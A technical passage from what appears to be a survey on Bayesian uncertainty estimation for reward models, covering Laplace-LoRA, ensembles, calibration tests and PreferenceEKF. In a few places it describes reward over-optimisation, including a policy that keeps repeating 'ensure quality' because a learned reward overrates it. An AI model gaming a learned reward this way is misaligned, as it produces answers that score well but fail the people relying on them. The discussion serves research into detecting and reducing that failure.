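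This shortcut makes the learner overconfident unless the designer rescales the result. Since w = p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, setting it to 1 gives every comparison at least four times its correct weight. In the example, the shortcut lowers the uncertainty from 1.70 to 0.83 for the complete answer and from 3.69 to 2.95 for the flattering one. Rescaling can't fully correct this, because the error varies between comparisons. When the model gives a preference 99% probability, the correct weight is about 0.01, so the shortcut weights that comparison about a hundred times too heavily.

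### The Laplace approximation on adapters

With a frozen backbone, the posterior can't express doubt about the features themselves. In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues extended the Laplace approximation to all the adapter weights of a fine-tuned language model, a method they call Laplace-LoRA. They later applied it to reward models. The pretrained weights stay frozen, and training proceeds as usual until the end. The reward is that of the trained model, and the uncertainty is

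u = √(gᵀ Σ g),

where Σ is the approximate covariance of the adapter weights. The vector g is the gradient of the reward, which contains the rate at which the reward changes with each adapter weight. For a linear last layer, the gradient is simply the embedding z, so this is the earlier formula with more weights included.

Even the adapters have too many weights for a full covariance matrix. Llama 2 7B, the model Yang and colleagues use in their experiments, has about 6 million adapter weights at rank 8, so the matrix would take about 144 terabytes. They therefore ignore correlations between different adapter matrices and approximate the curvature within each one by combining two smaller matrices, called Kronecker factors. For an adapter matrix of 8 × 4,096, one factor is only 8 × 8, but the other is 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the weight matrix that the adapter leaves unchanged. They store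 a low-rank approximation of the large factor and build it incrementally, so the full factor never has to be in memory.

This adds little memory or time to training. In the reported tests, memory use rose by about 1–5%. Training time rose by 2–14%, but the software computed the curvature ten times per run, and computing it once would add an estimated 1% or so. The method adds more computation to scoring. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it has to run backwards through the model at test time to obtain the gradient, which limits its use where computing resources are scarce.

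The 2023 experiments used multiple-choice questions, not rewards. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. On a small dataset of common-sense questions, the error was 31.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, 29.4% for dropout and 24.7% for an ensemble of three adapters. Applying the Laplace approximation to the last layer's adapter alone gave 22.8%, and applying it to all adapters gave 2.1%. A simpler version that ignored all correlations between weights gave no consistent improvement.

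These results may not carry over to reward models. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number chosen on held-out data, came close to the Laplace method in the 2023 paper and had a lower calibration error on one of the six datasets. Samplawski and colleagues also find it competitive on a standard test for these methods. Dividing by one number can correct general overconfidence, but it can't show that one answer is less familiar than another. Tests that temperature scaling does well on are therefore a poor measure of the kind of uncertainty needed for the flattering answer.

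### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network represents many plausible reward functions with one network. It takes a random index i as an extra input, and each value of the index gives a different reward function. In a common design, a small network e reads the embedding and the index, and adds a correction to the reward of a base model:

r_i(x, y) = r_base(x, y) + e(z, i).

The reward estimate and its uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted reward over many random values of the index i. The backbone can stay frozen and runs once per answer, while the small network e runs once per index. Designers usually build into e a random function that training never changes. This function makes the reward functions for different indices differ from the start, and training brings them into agreement only where comparisons require it.

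Several of the earlier methods fit this form. If the index is a whole number from 1 to K that selects one of K heads, the network is an ensemble of heads. If the index is a list of independent standard normal numbers and e = i·(Lz), where LᵀL = H⁻¹, the rewards have the same mean and variance as in the last-layer Laplace approximation. A non-linear e can represent distributions that aren't Gaussian. The width of the distribution depends on how the designer sets the fixed random function and trains the rest, so it won't necessarily match the posterior's width.

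The table compares the computational requirements for a reward model with 7 billion weights and a 4,096-number embedding, with each number stored in four bytes. The adapters are the same size as those in the 2023 experiments.

| Method | What is uncertain | Training | Extra storage | Scoring one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble of 5 | Every weight | 5 full runs | 112 GB | 5 passes |
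| 20 heads | The heads | Heads only | 43 MB | 1 pass, then 20 heads |
| 8 adapters | Adapters and last layers | 8 adapter runs | About 190 MB | 8 passes |
| Dropout on the embedding | Which embedding numbers count | 1 run | None | 1 pass, then the last layer 20 times |
| Laplace, last layer | Last-layer weights | 1 run and 1 pass over the data | 67 MB | 1 pass and a matrix product |
| Laplace, adapters | Adapter weights | 1 adapter run plus about 1% | Compressed curvature factors | 1 pass forwards and 1 backwards |
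| Epistemic neural network | The small network's output | The small network | Usually small | 1 pass, then the small network once per index |

The methods with one pass per answer are those that freeze the embedding or vary only what happens after it. To represent uncertainty about the features, a developer has to pay for more passes or for gradients. (*RewardUQ*'s own comparison of four of these methods found no consistent winner.)

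### Models that output a mean and a variance

Some reward models output two numbers for each answer, a mean reward and a variance. These usually measure something different from r and u, despite looking similar. *RewardUQ* explains that such a model assumes the reward itself varies at random around its mean r(x, y) with variance s²(x, y). The predicted preference is then the average of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + ε) over random noise ε, whose variance is the sum of the two answers' variances. More noise moves the prediction towards 0.5.

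This variance measures aleatoric noise in the labels, such as disagreement between annotators. It does not reliably identify unfamiliar answers, because a network can output a small variance for an answer unlike anything in its training data.

The data may not even determine this variance. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 73% of the time. A reward difference of 1 with no noise in the rewards would produce this rate, and so would a difference of 2 if each reward has a standard deviation of 2. Telling these explanations apart requires comparisons with other answers and assumptions about how the noise varies.

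An ensemble of such models can represent both kinds of uncertainty. The average of the predicted variances measures noise, and the spread of the predicted means measures ignorance. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that combined the two and improved results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

### Choosing the best of n answers

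Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper was an early test of whether a Laplace posterior can reduce reward over-optimisation, in which answers score ever higher on the learned reward while their real quality falls. In an extreme example from the paper, a language model that had been trained for a long time on a learned reward was asked to name a company that gives back to its community, and it kept repeating phrases like "ensure quality". The learned reward model scored this answer 7.1, while a larger reward model scored it −0.9.

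The main experiment used best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n answers to a prompt and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. A larger n makes it more likely that the answers include a good one, but also more likely that they include a bad one that the reward model overrates.

No human judged the answers in the experiment. A reward model with 7 billion weights, trained on human preferences, played the part of the person. It labelled pairs of answers, and Yang and colleagues used these labels to train a much smaller reward model with 70 million weights. They applied Laplace-LoRA to the small model and ranked answers by

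r − k × u  or  r − k × u²,

where k sets how strongly uncertainty counts against an answer. The large model then scored the winners.

Yang and colleagues had a language model with 1.4 billion parameters write 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They sorted the answers by the small model's score. Using the same answers for every n, they calculated how often each one would score highest among n random answers, then averaged the large model's scores, weighted by these frequencies. For example, with four answers and n = 2, there are six pairs. The top answer scores highest in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none.

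Without an uncertainty penalty, the large model's scores for the winners eventually fell as n grew, although the small model's scores kept rising. Subtracting a penalty based on the Laplace uncertainty improved the results considerably. The two forms of penalty performed about equally well, though u² may have done slightly better at smaller n. An ensemble of reward models without Laplace uncertainty also did much better than the single model, and applying Laplace-LoRA to each member improved the results further.

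For that combination, Yang and colleagues treated the members as independent. With K members whose Laplace variances are u₁² to u_K², the variance of their average is then

u² = (u₁² + … + u_K²) / K².

This formula leaves out disagreement between the members. If two members score an answer 5 and −3, each with a variance of 1, the formula gives a variance of 0.5. Treating the two as equally plausible descriptions of the reward gives a variance of 17, of which 16 comes from their disagreement. The combined method therefore didn't use much of the information an ensemble provides, which makes its gains somewhat surprising. One possible explanation is that averaging the scores already removed many of the individual members' errors.

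The experiment shows that the uncertainty was useful when a small reward model approximated a large one. It doesn't show that the intervals were correct, or that they covered mistakes in what the large model had learned about what people want. The reward model was also very small by 2026 standards.

### Later methods and what developers use

Newer methods try to avoid the extra computation the Laplace approximation needs at scoring time. In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every weight in the adapter matrix A during fine-tuning. The related method ScalaBL learns a distribution over only as many numbers as the adapter's rank, and the adapter's matrices A and B turn each sample into a full set of weight changes. Both use variational inference, and the benchmark averages ten samples for each prediction. TFB adds random noise to a trained adapter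 and searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance within a chosen tolerance. It needs no further training, but the width of its distribution depends on the tolerance as well as the data.

Those methods were built for language models in general, and the benchmark tests them on question answering and images. On one of its datasets, all of them converge to similar performance as the training set grows, as expected, since more data leaves less uncertainty to represent. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* applies variational inference directly to rewards. Its model infers a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations in the input. The posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior, so the model can adapt to new preferences without retraining.

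Cercola and colleagues recount that the original 2017 version of RLHF estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of reward predictors to choose which comparisons to ask for, and that its creators noted this made results worse on some tasks. *RewardUQ* reports that most approaches now rely on a single estimate of the reward. Industry researchers are working on alternatives (the 2024 best-of-n paper had two authors at Huawei), but that experiment, like the others described here, was a research test and not part of training a deployed assistant.

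One obstacle in practice is that developers often use reward models that someone else trained. Ono and colleagues point out that the training comparisons are then frequently unavailable, and without them a developer can't build the Hessian. They first considered letting all the reward model's weights vary, but this requires a separate gradient for every answer and ran out of memory even with relatively small reward models. Their solution varies only the last layer and needs no training data. For several answers to the same prompt, it computes

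Δ = |reward − average reward| / |embedding − average embedding|.

Δ is the smallest change to the last layer's weights that would move an answer's score from above average to below, or the reverse. A small Δ means the reward model's rating of the answer is fragile.

The formula treats changes in every direction as equally plausible. It therefore gives the same Δ to two answers whose scores are equally far above average and whose embeddings are equally far from the average, even if one stands out for completeness, which the comparisons covered, and the other for flattery, which they barely covered. Distinguishing them requires the matrix H. Anyone who releases a reward model with a 4,096-number embedding could include H as a 67-megabyte file without releasing the comparisons.

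## Checking whether an approximate posterior can be trusted

The reward and its error margin look normal even when a random walk stopped too early, a Gaussian was fitted to a lopsided posterior, or the members of an ensemble share a mistake. Developers have several tests for such faults. It makes sense to start with the one that takes the least computation, because a failure there makes the later results hard to interpret.

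### Whether the random walk has converged

A random walk that has explored the whole posterior should give the same answer wherever it started. Developers test this by running several walks from widely spread starting points and comparing them with a statistic called R̂ (R-hat). For a single quantity, such as the reward for grass, take M chains of N samples each. Then

W = the average variance within a chain,

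B = N × the variance of the M chain averages,

R̂ = √( ((N − 1)/N × W + B/N) / W ).

If the chains agree, B/N is close to zero and R̂ is close to 1. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so R̂ also rises when a single chain is still drifting.

Suppose the demonstrations on a grid fit two explanations, one in which the corner is rewarding and one in which everything else is unpleasant. Four walks of 1,000 samples each estimate the corner's reward. Two settle around +1 and two around −1, each with a variance of 0.25. Each walk looks stable on its own. Together they give B/N = 1.14 and an R̂ of about 2.4, so the developer knows the walks aren't crossing between the explanations.

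The usual threshold for R̂ used to be 1.1, which four chains could pass even if two of them had averages 1.2 standard deviations apart. Vehtari and colleagues recommend 1.01, which reduces that gap to just under 0.4. They also found that the older R̂ misses some faults. In one simulation, they gave one of four chains only a third of the variance of the others, and the old R̂ stayed well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions because the averages matched. Their version replaces the samples with their ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values. It also repeats the calculation on distances from the median to detect differences in spread.

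Chains can have a good R̂ and still contain too few samples. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and getting an effective sample size above 400. They also check the tails separately, because a chain can sample the middle of a distribution well before it has explored the extremes. The tail check matters to anyone who judges a policy by its 5th percentile. At the speeds Bajgar and colleagues measured on a 144-state grid, PolicyWalk would take about 27 hours to produce 400 effective samples, and ValueWalk would take about five minutes.

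R̂ can't reveal a peak that every walk has missed. If three quarters of the starting points lead to one peak and the walks can't cross to the other, all four walks will end up in the same peak 32% of the time, and R̂ will be close to 1. R̂ also doesn't apply to variational methods, ensembles or the Laplace approximation, which have no walks to compare.

### Simulated people with known rewards

Simulation-based calibration works for any method that can produce posterior samples. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the procedure, which for reward learning looks like this:

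1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate a person's choices under it, using the assumed model of the human.
3. Run the learner on those choices and draw L posterior samples.
4. Count how many samples put the quantity of interest (the reward for grass, say) below its true value.
5. Repeat with many simulated people and plot the counts as a histogram.

If the computation is exact, the true reward function and the posterior samples come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to take any place in the order and every count from 0 to L has the same probability. If the computation is not exact, the shape of the histogram indicates what has gone wrong.

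| Histogram | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Flat | None detected |
| Hump in the middle | Posterior too wide on average |
| U shape | Posterior too narrow on average |
| Slope towards high counts | Posterior values too low |
| Spikes at both ends | Posterior samples correlated with each other |

A single simulated person isn't enough, as an example adapted from Talts and colleagues shows. A weight has a standard normal prior and a true value of 0, and the learner gets one measurement of 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The correct 90% interval runs from 0.04 to 2.36, which excludes 0. A faulty program that uses ten times the correct variances gives an interval from −2.5 to 4.9, which includes 0. The faulty program would look better in this trial, but over many trials its histogram would show a hump.

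Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulated datasets per bar, so a histogram with 20 bars needs 400. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) used 1,000 datasets with 500 posterior samples each. On the 144-state grid, a test of that size would take ValueWalk about four and a half days on one processor and PolicyWalk nearly four years, although the runs are independent and can be split across many machines. The test takes far less computation for a Laplace approximation on the last layer, because the embeddings stay the same and the developer only has to draw weights from the prior, simulate new labels for the existing pairs and refit that layer. An ordinary ensemble can't be tested this way because it doesn't state a prior to draw from.

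A flat histogram doesn't guarantee that the posterior is correct, because a learner that ignores the data and returns the prior also produces one. To catch this, the developer can use the likelihood of the simulated choices as the quantity in step 4, since the reward function that generated the choices usually fits them better than a random draw from the prior. The histogram can also look flat when the posterior is too narrow for some people and too wide for others, because these errors can cancel out.

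The procedure tests only the computation, because the simulated people follow the assumed model exactly. It can't reveal a wrong β or any other mistake about how people choose. A developer can still use it to measure how much such a mistake would matter, by generating data from one model and fitting another. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) does this and compares methods by how far their histograms depart from flat. Suppose each human answer works like a noisy measurement of a weight, and people are five times noisier than the learner assumes. With plenty of data, the learner's 90% intervals would contain the true weight only about 26% of the time.

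### A slow sampler on a small problem

Simulation-based calibration averages over many datasets, so checking the posterior for one particular dataset requires a trusted answer to compare it with, usually from a slow sampler on a small problem. Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk as this reference to test QVIRL and AVRIL. One of their measures was the logarithm of the probability density that each posterior gave to the true reward. It averaged −2.43 for ValueWalk, −2.44 for QVIRL and −7.57 for AVRIL, so AVRIL typically gave the true reward a density about 170 times lower than ValueWalk did. Posteriors that are too wide or too narrow both score badly on this measure, so a learner can't do well by returning a vague prior.

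A developer can also get a reference posterior for part of a large model. If the backbone is frozen, a sampler can draw the last layer's weights without running the backbone again, and the developer can compare the samples with the Laplace approximation. The two can differ noticeably when there is little data, for example when one weight has a prior standard deviation of 2 and the only data is a single comparison in which the preferred answer is 2 higher on that weight's feature.

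| Posterior for the weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that the weight is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.46 | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.21 |

The Laplace approximation is centred on the posterior's peak and misses its longer upper tail, though the difference shrinks as comparisons accumulate. But even the exact posterior over the last layer treats the features as certain, so agreement between the two wouldn't show that freezing the backbone was safe. Results from small grids are also limited evidence, because an approximation can be accurate with a few actions and poor with many.

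### Counting how often the intervals contain the truth

When the true rewards are known, the developer can count how many of the learner's intervals contain them. About 90% of the 90% intervals should do so. With 100 independent trials, the standard error of the count is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. Coverage of 84% is two standard errors too low. A correct learner would do that badly about 4% of the time, so the result is suspicious and calls for more trials. Coverage of 52%, which is what AVRIL achieved on the grids, is almost 13 standard errors too low and rules out bad luck.

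Rewards inferred from the same demonstrations are not independent trials, so Bajgar and colleagues calculated their standard errors from the variation between 100 grids. ValueWalk's coverage was 88.8%, with a standard error of 0.4 points, so even the reference sampler fell about three standard errors short of 90%. This shortfall is probably real, but too small to affect the comparison with AVRIL.

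Good coverage at 90% gives little information about rare, serious risks. Correct 99% intervals miss the truth once in 100 trials on average, but 37% of 100-trial tests will have no misses. With 1,000 trials, the expected number of misses is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the test is still only a rough check on the tails of the posterior, which matter most to a cautious designer.

### Predicting choices the learner has not seen

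Nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so coverage tests need simulated people. With real people, developers check whether the learner predicts choices that they kept out of the training data. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer groups the predictions into bins by their stated probability and computes

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|.

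If the learner predicts people's choices with 80% confidence in one bin of comparisons, and people agree with 72% of those predictions, that bin adds 8 percentage points times its share of the data to the expected calibration error.

This test uses real behaviour, so it can expose a bad model of the human as well as a bad computation, but it can also miss a bad model. The traveller described earlier takes the motorway on wet days and the coast road on dry ones, and 70% of days are wet. A learner with no weather feature can lower β until it predicts a 70% chance of the motorway every day. Its calibration error is then zero, even though it has missed what the traveller cares about. Splitting the days by weather would reveal the fault, but only someone who already suspected that weather mattered would think to do that.

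When several people have judged the same pair, a developer can compare the predictions with the share of votes. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), ensembles of two to four reward models often matched the votes on new prompts noticeably better than a single model that always chose the majority's answer. The spread of those ensembles represents differences between people, so it shouldn't shrink with more data. A good match with the votes therefore doesn't show that an ensemble measures uncertainty due to limited data.

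### Four methods under the same tests

*RewardUQ* applies tests of this kind to four methods for large reward models: ensembles of 20 heads, ensembles of eight adapters, dropout with a DPO reward, and the Laplace approximation on a linear last layer. It starts from Qwen3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models that their developers had already tuned for reward modelling on about 26 million preference pairs. Computing requirements limited dropout and the adapter ensembles to models of up to 4 billion weights.

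The team chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, using about 1,000 comparisons for validation. They then trained on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The final test was RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

*RewardUQ* measures accuracy by the win rate w, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. It calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Let CT be the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and CF the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

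CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Three invented models show how the score behaves.

| Model | Win rate | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 40% | 2% | 0.42 |
| Always confident | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Always confident, more accurate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.62 |

The cautious model makes only a tenth as many confident mistakes as the second, but scores only slightly higher. The third has no useful uncertainty estimates but scores higher than both. The score depends heavily on accuracy, so a high rank doesn't by itself mean good uncertainty estimates. The score also depends on how wide the designer makes the intervals, and *RewardUQ* set different widths for different methods.

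For calibration, *RewardUQ* reports the ECE and a second measure for the intervals. The highest and lowest plausible rewards for two answers give an upper and a lower bound on the probability that people prefer the first. If the rewards are 1 ± 0.5 and 0 ± 0.5, the bounds are σ(0) = 0.50 and σ(2) = 0.88. The bound error is

Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × max(average lower bound − observed frequency, 0).

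Upper bounds give the same result, because an upper bound for one answer is a lower bound for the other. The measure penalises only wrong bounds, so a model that always gave bounds of 0 and 1 would have no error but would be useless.

The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the backbone improved significantly when they started from a Skywork model. When they started from plain Qwen3, they did worse than the adapter and dropout methods, which can change the features during training. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work, which started from general models, could have done better with a different starting point.

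The advantage of the Skywork models makes the posterior harder to interpret. Their features already reflect 26 million preference pairs, about 400 times as many as in UltraFeedback, but the Laplace uncertainty reflects only the comparisons in the final stage of training. The method may work better in practice with these features, but the posterior captures less of what the model has learned about what people want.

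Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. Confident correct predictions became more common, but confident mistakes did not fall as quickly, and *RewardUQ* attributes the levelling-off to overconfidence in larger models. Smaller models gave more predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident in their other predictions. Calibration was otherwise similar across methods, with ECE typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04, though bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model.

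To study the uncertainty estimates separately, *RewardUQ* did not train language models on these rewards. Its results therefore don't show which method would best prevent over-optimisation.

### How closely disagreement follows error

Uncertainty estimates can be well calibrated on average without identifying which predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, demonstrated this early on using comparisons of text summaries. They trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated it as an oracle, a stand-in for the person, with known true probabilities. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from the oracle. The members of an ensemble started from the same language model, with up to 1.3 billion weights, but each had its own randomly initialized last layer and its own random sample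 of the comparisons.

For each test pair, Gleave and Irving measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence from the oracle's prediction, and its uncertainty as the variance between members. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The reward models' predictions were still well calibrated. In a separate test with human labels, choosing the comparisons on which members disagreed most was no better than choosing at random.

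Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They tested only summaries, using models that are very small by current standards. The oracle also came from the same model family as the ensembles, which may have made its judgements unusually easy to match.

More recent evidence is more favourable. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained language models to search for pairs of answers on which an ensemble of preference models disagrees, as candidates for extra human labels. In small experiments with an artificial oracle, they found that disagreement was informative about error. On held-out prompts, the search also produced a larger share of pairs on which disagreement was high and the ensemble reversed the oracle's preference. Formenti and colleagues call the link between disagreement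 and error heuristic, because members can agree on a wrong preference or disagree when their average is right.

There is little direct evidence on reward models under distribution shift, where new inputs differ from the training data. The closest recent result concerns world models, which predict what happens next in an environment. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that the rank correlation between disagreement and error in a five-member ensemble was 0.678 on behaviour similar to the training data, but only 0.027 on random behaviour. If reward ensembles behave the same way, their disagreement would not reliably indicate error in unfamiliar situations, where a warning would be most useful.

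### Why ensemble members make the same mistakes

Suppose each ensemble member's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for all members, and an individual part. Disagreement between members measures only the individual part. Adding members averages out the individual errors but does not reduce the shared one, so the average of a very large ensemble can be very precise and still be wrong.

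*Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate how users would answer questions, and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was shared and 42% was not. If five reward models had the same split and each had a total error variance of 1, the error variance of their average would be 0.58 + 0.42/5 = 0.66. Estimating that variance from the models' disagreement, on the assumption that their errors are independent, would give 0.42/5 = 0.08, which is about eight times too small.

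Reward models in an ensemble can share errors for several reasons. They usually train on the same comparisons, including the same mislabelled ones. They use the same model of the human, so if annotators favour long answers, every member learns to favour them too. They may also share nearly all their weights. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward heads share one language model with about 2 billion weights, and only 20,480 weights differ between members.

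Those heads still disagreed on the test data, which the paper interprets as meaningful variation in what they had learned. But fully trained linear heads on the same frozen backbone should barely disagree, so some of the disagreement may depend on each head's initial weights and when training stopped.

Disagreement can also look larger than it is. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions. The median variance of their scores for preferred answers ranged from 3.81 to 5.14 across the four parts of RewardBench, but some of this variance came from constant offsets, which don't affect which answer is chosen. The models agreed much more closely on the difference in score between two answers, at least on reasoning questions. *Wrong Together* likewise found that disagreement predicted errors better for differences between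 estimates than for their absolute levels.

Gleave and Irving proposed building the ensemble from models with different pretraining, but this made little difference in *Wrong Together*'s tests with simulated users. With only one model from each pretraining family, a wrong estimate of a difference had more disagreement than a right one 88% of the time, compared with 87% for the full ensemble. Different developers train on much of the same text, so their models may also share errors. New human judgements can expose shared errors that adding more models of the same kind can't.

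### Different actions from the same predictions

Even perfect predictions of human choices don't guarantee good actions. On the grids, AVRIL's predicted choices were almost as close to the reference as QVIRL's, but a policy trained on AVRIL's average reward did worse than acting at random. AVRIL uses separate networks for predictions and rewards, so its predictions can be reasonable while its rewards are badly wrong.

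The problem remains when the computation is exact. A traveller who only wants speed and one who also gets seasick choose the same roads, though only the first would take a faster ferry. The two candidates therefore score equally on any held-out set of road trips. The random walks can converge, the histogram can be flat and the intervals can have the right coverage, while the relative probability of the two candidates is still set entirely by the prior.

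A designer can find such cases by comparing the prior and the posterior for the decision at hand. If the road trips have left the relative odds of these two candidates unchanged, the recommendation about the ferry depends on the designer's assumption about seasickness. A single question about boats could supply the missing evidence, which more road trips won't provide.

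## Updating the posterior and choosing what to ask next

When the traveller answers a question about boats, the learner updates its posterior. With three candidates in a table, this takes three multiplications and a rescaling. With larger hypothesis spaces, the amount of computation depends on how the learner stores the posterior.

### What one new answer costs

A learner that uses a random walk can rerun it on the enlarged dataset. Starting from the last sample shortens the burn-in, but the learner still needs new samples. On a 144-state grid, ValueWalk would take about five minutes to produce 400 effective samples after each new demonstration.

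Reweighting the old samples is much faster. The learner multiplies the weight of each sampled reward function r by P(new answer | r) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This needs no planning even for demonstrations if the learner has stored each sample's optimal action values.

The drawback is that the weights soon concentrate on a few samples. Suppose a learner draws five samples from a normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, over how much more the motorway is worth than the coast road. The traveller then takes the motorway every time. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.

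| Motorway choices | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 3.8 |
| 5 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

After 20 choices, the weighted samples have a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The exact posterior has a mean of about 2.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, with 87% of its probability above 2, where the learner has no samples. Reweighting can't create new candidates, so it makes the learner overconfident in the best existing ones.

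Drawing more samples solves this problem when there is one weight to estimate, but not when there are many. Suppose the new answers provide as much information about each weight as a measurement whose error has half the weight's current standard deviation. At best, the effective sample size falls to 60% of its previous value with one weight, 0.6% with ten, and practically zero with 64. The learner therefore has to run the sampler again whenever the effective sample size gets too low.

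A Gaussian posterior is easier to update. For a linear last layer with weights θ and covariance Σ, let d be the preferred answer's embedding minus the other's, p the predicted probability of that preference, and w = p(1 − p). Then

new Σ = Σ − w Σd dᵀΣ / (1 + w dᵀΣd),

new θ = θ + (1 − p) × (new Σ) × d.

With 4,096 features, the update takes about 34 million multiplications, compared with about 10¹² to rebuild the Hessian from 62,000 comparisons. The update is approximate because w is not recalculated for older comparisons. It also requires the features to stay fixed. Cercola and colleagues retrain the last two layers of their reward model, about 6 million weights, after every 200 comparisons. This changes all the features, so the old matrix no longer applies.

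### PreferenceEKF

The two equations above are a step of an extended Kalman filter. Engineers use Kalman filters to track hidden quantities, such as an aircraft's position, from a series of noisy measurements. The extended version approximates curved relationships with a straight line at the current estimate. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies it to neural reward models, with the network's parameters as the hidden quantity and each preference as a measurement.

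Their method, PreferenceEKF, varies the network in only 200 directions. It first trains the network on eight comparisons and records the parameters at 200 points along the way. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the main directions in which they moved. The parameters become

θ = θ₀ + Az,

where θ₀ is the end point of this training, the columns of A are the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers with a Gaussian posterior. Its covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries. Any reward function outside this slice of the parameter space has a prior probability of zero.

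For each new comparison with answer y (1 or 0), the filter predicts a probability p and computes its gradient g with respect to z. With μ and Σ as the current mean and covariance of z, it calculates

S = gᵀΣg + V,  K = Σg / S,

new μ = μ + K(y − p),  new Σ = Σ − S K Kᵀ.

V is the assumed variance of the noise in the answer. Before each step, the filter adds 0.0001 to the variance in every direction, so it gradually discounts old evidence.

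A yes-or-no answer has a variance of p(1 − p), but Zhou and Biyik fix the variance V at 0.07 to allow for mistaken labels. This choice affects how much one answer changes the posterior. For example, a learner might have a single weight with a standard normal prior and see a comparison in which the preferred option is 2 higher on that weight's feature.

| Update | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
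| Exact posterior | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Kalman step with V = 0.25, which is p(1 − p) here | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Kalman step with V = 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

The fixed value makes the learner overconfident in this case. Zhou and Biyik reduce the error from the linear approximation by repeating it five times per answer, but they report that performance is sensitive to all the noise settings.

They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks involving walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each learner received the eight initial comparisons and then 60 more, with labels generated from the true reward and roughly 5–15% of them wrong. One version of the learner chose its questions, and the other drew them at random. The score measures how well the learner predicted 3,000 held-out comparisons over the whole run.

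| Method | Gain from choosing questions | p-value of the gain | PreferenceEKF's lead when both choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| MCMC on the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Laplace, whole network | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |

Choosing questions instead of asking random ones improved PreferenceEKF only slightly, and the gain wasn't statistically significant. Even with random questions, PreferenceEKF would be about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen questions. In this experiment, how the learner represented and updated its beliefs mattered more than which questions it asked.

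A run in which the learner chose its questions took 12.1 minutes with PreferenceEKF, about five times as long with the ensemble, 354.6 minutes with the Laplace approximation and 780.2 minutes with MCMC. At each update, PreferenceEKF processes only the newest answer, while the others reprocessed all the data. When Zhou and Biyik gave every method similar compute, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace learners failed to converge. They did not test a last-layer Laplace approximation with the fast update above, which would have been the closest competitor.

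The networks had just two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for the largest reward models. The method predicted better than the others, but policies trained on each method's rewards performed about equally well. On comparisons labelled by crowd workers, no method predicted well and none gained from choosing its questions. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a Gaussian can't represent because it has only one peak.

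### Which question to ask

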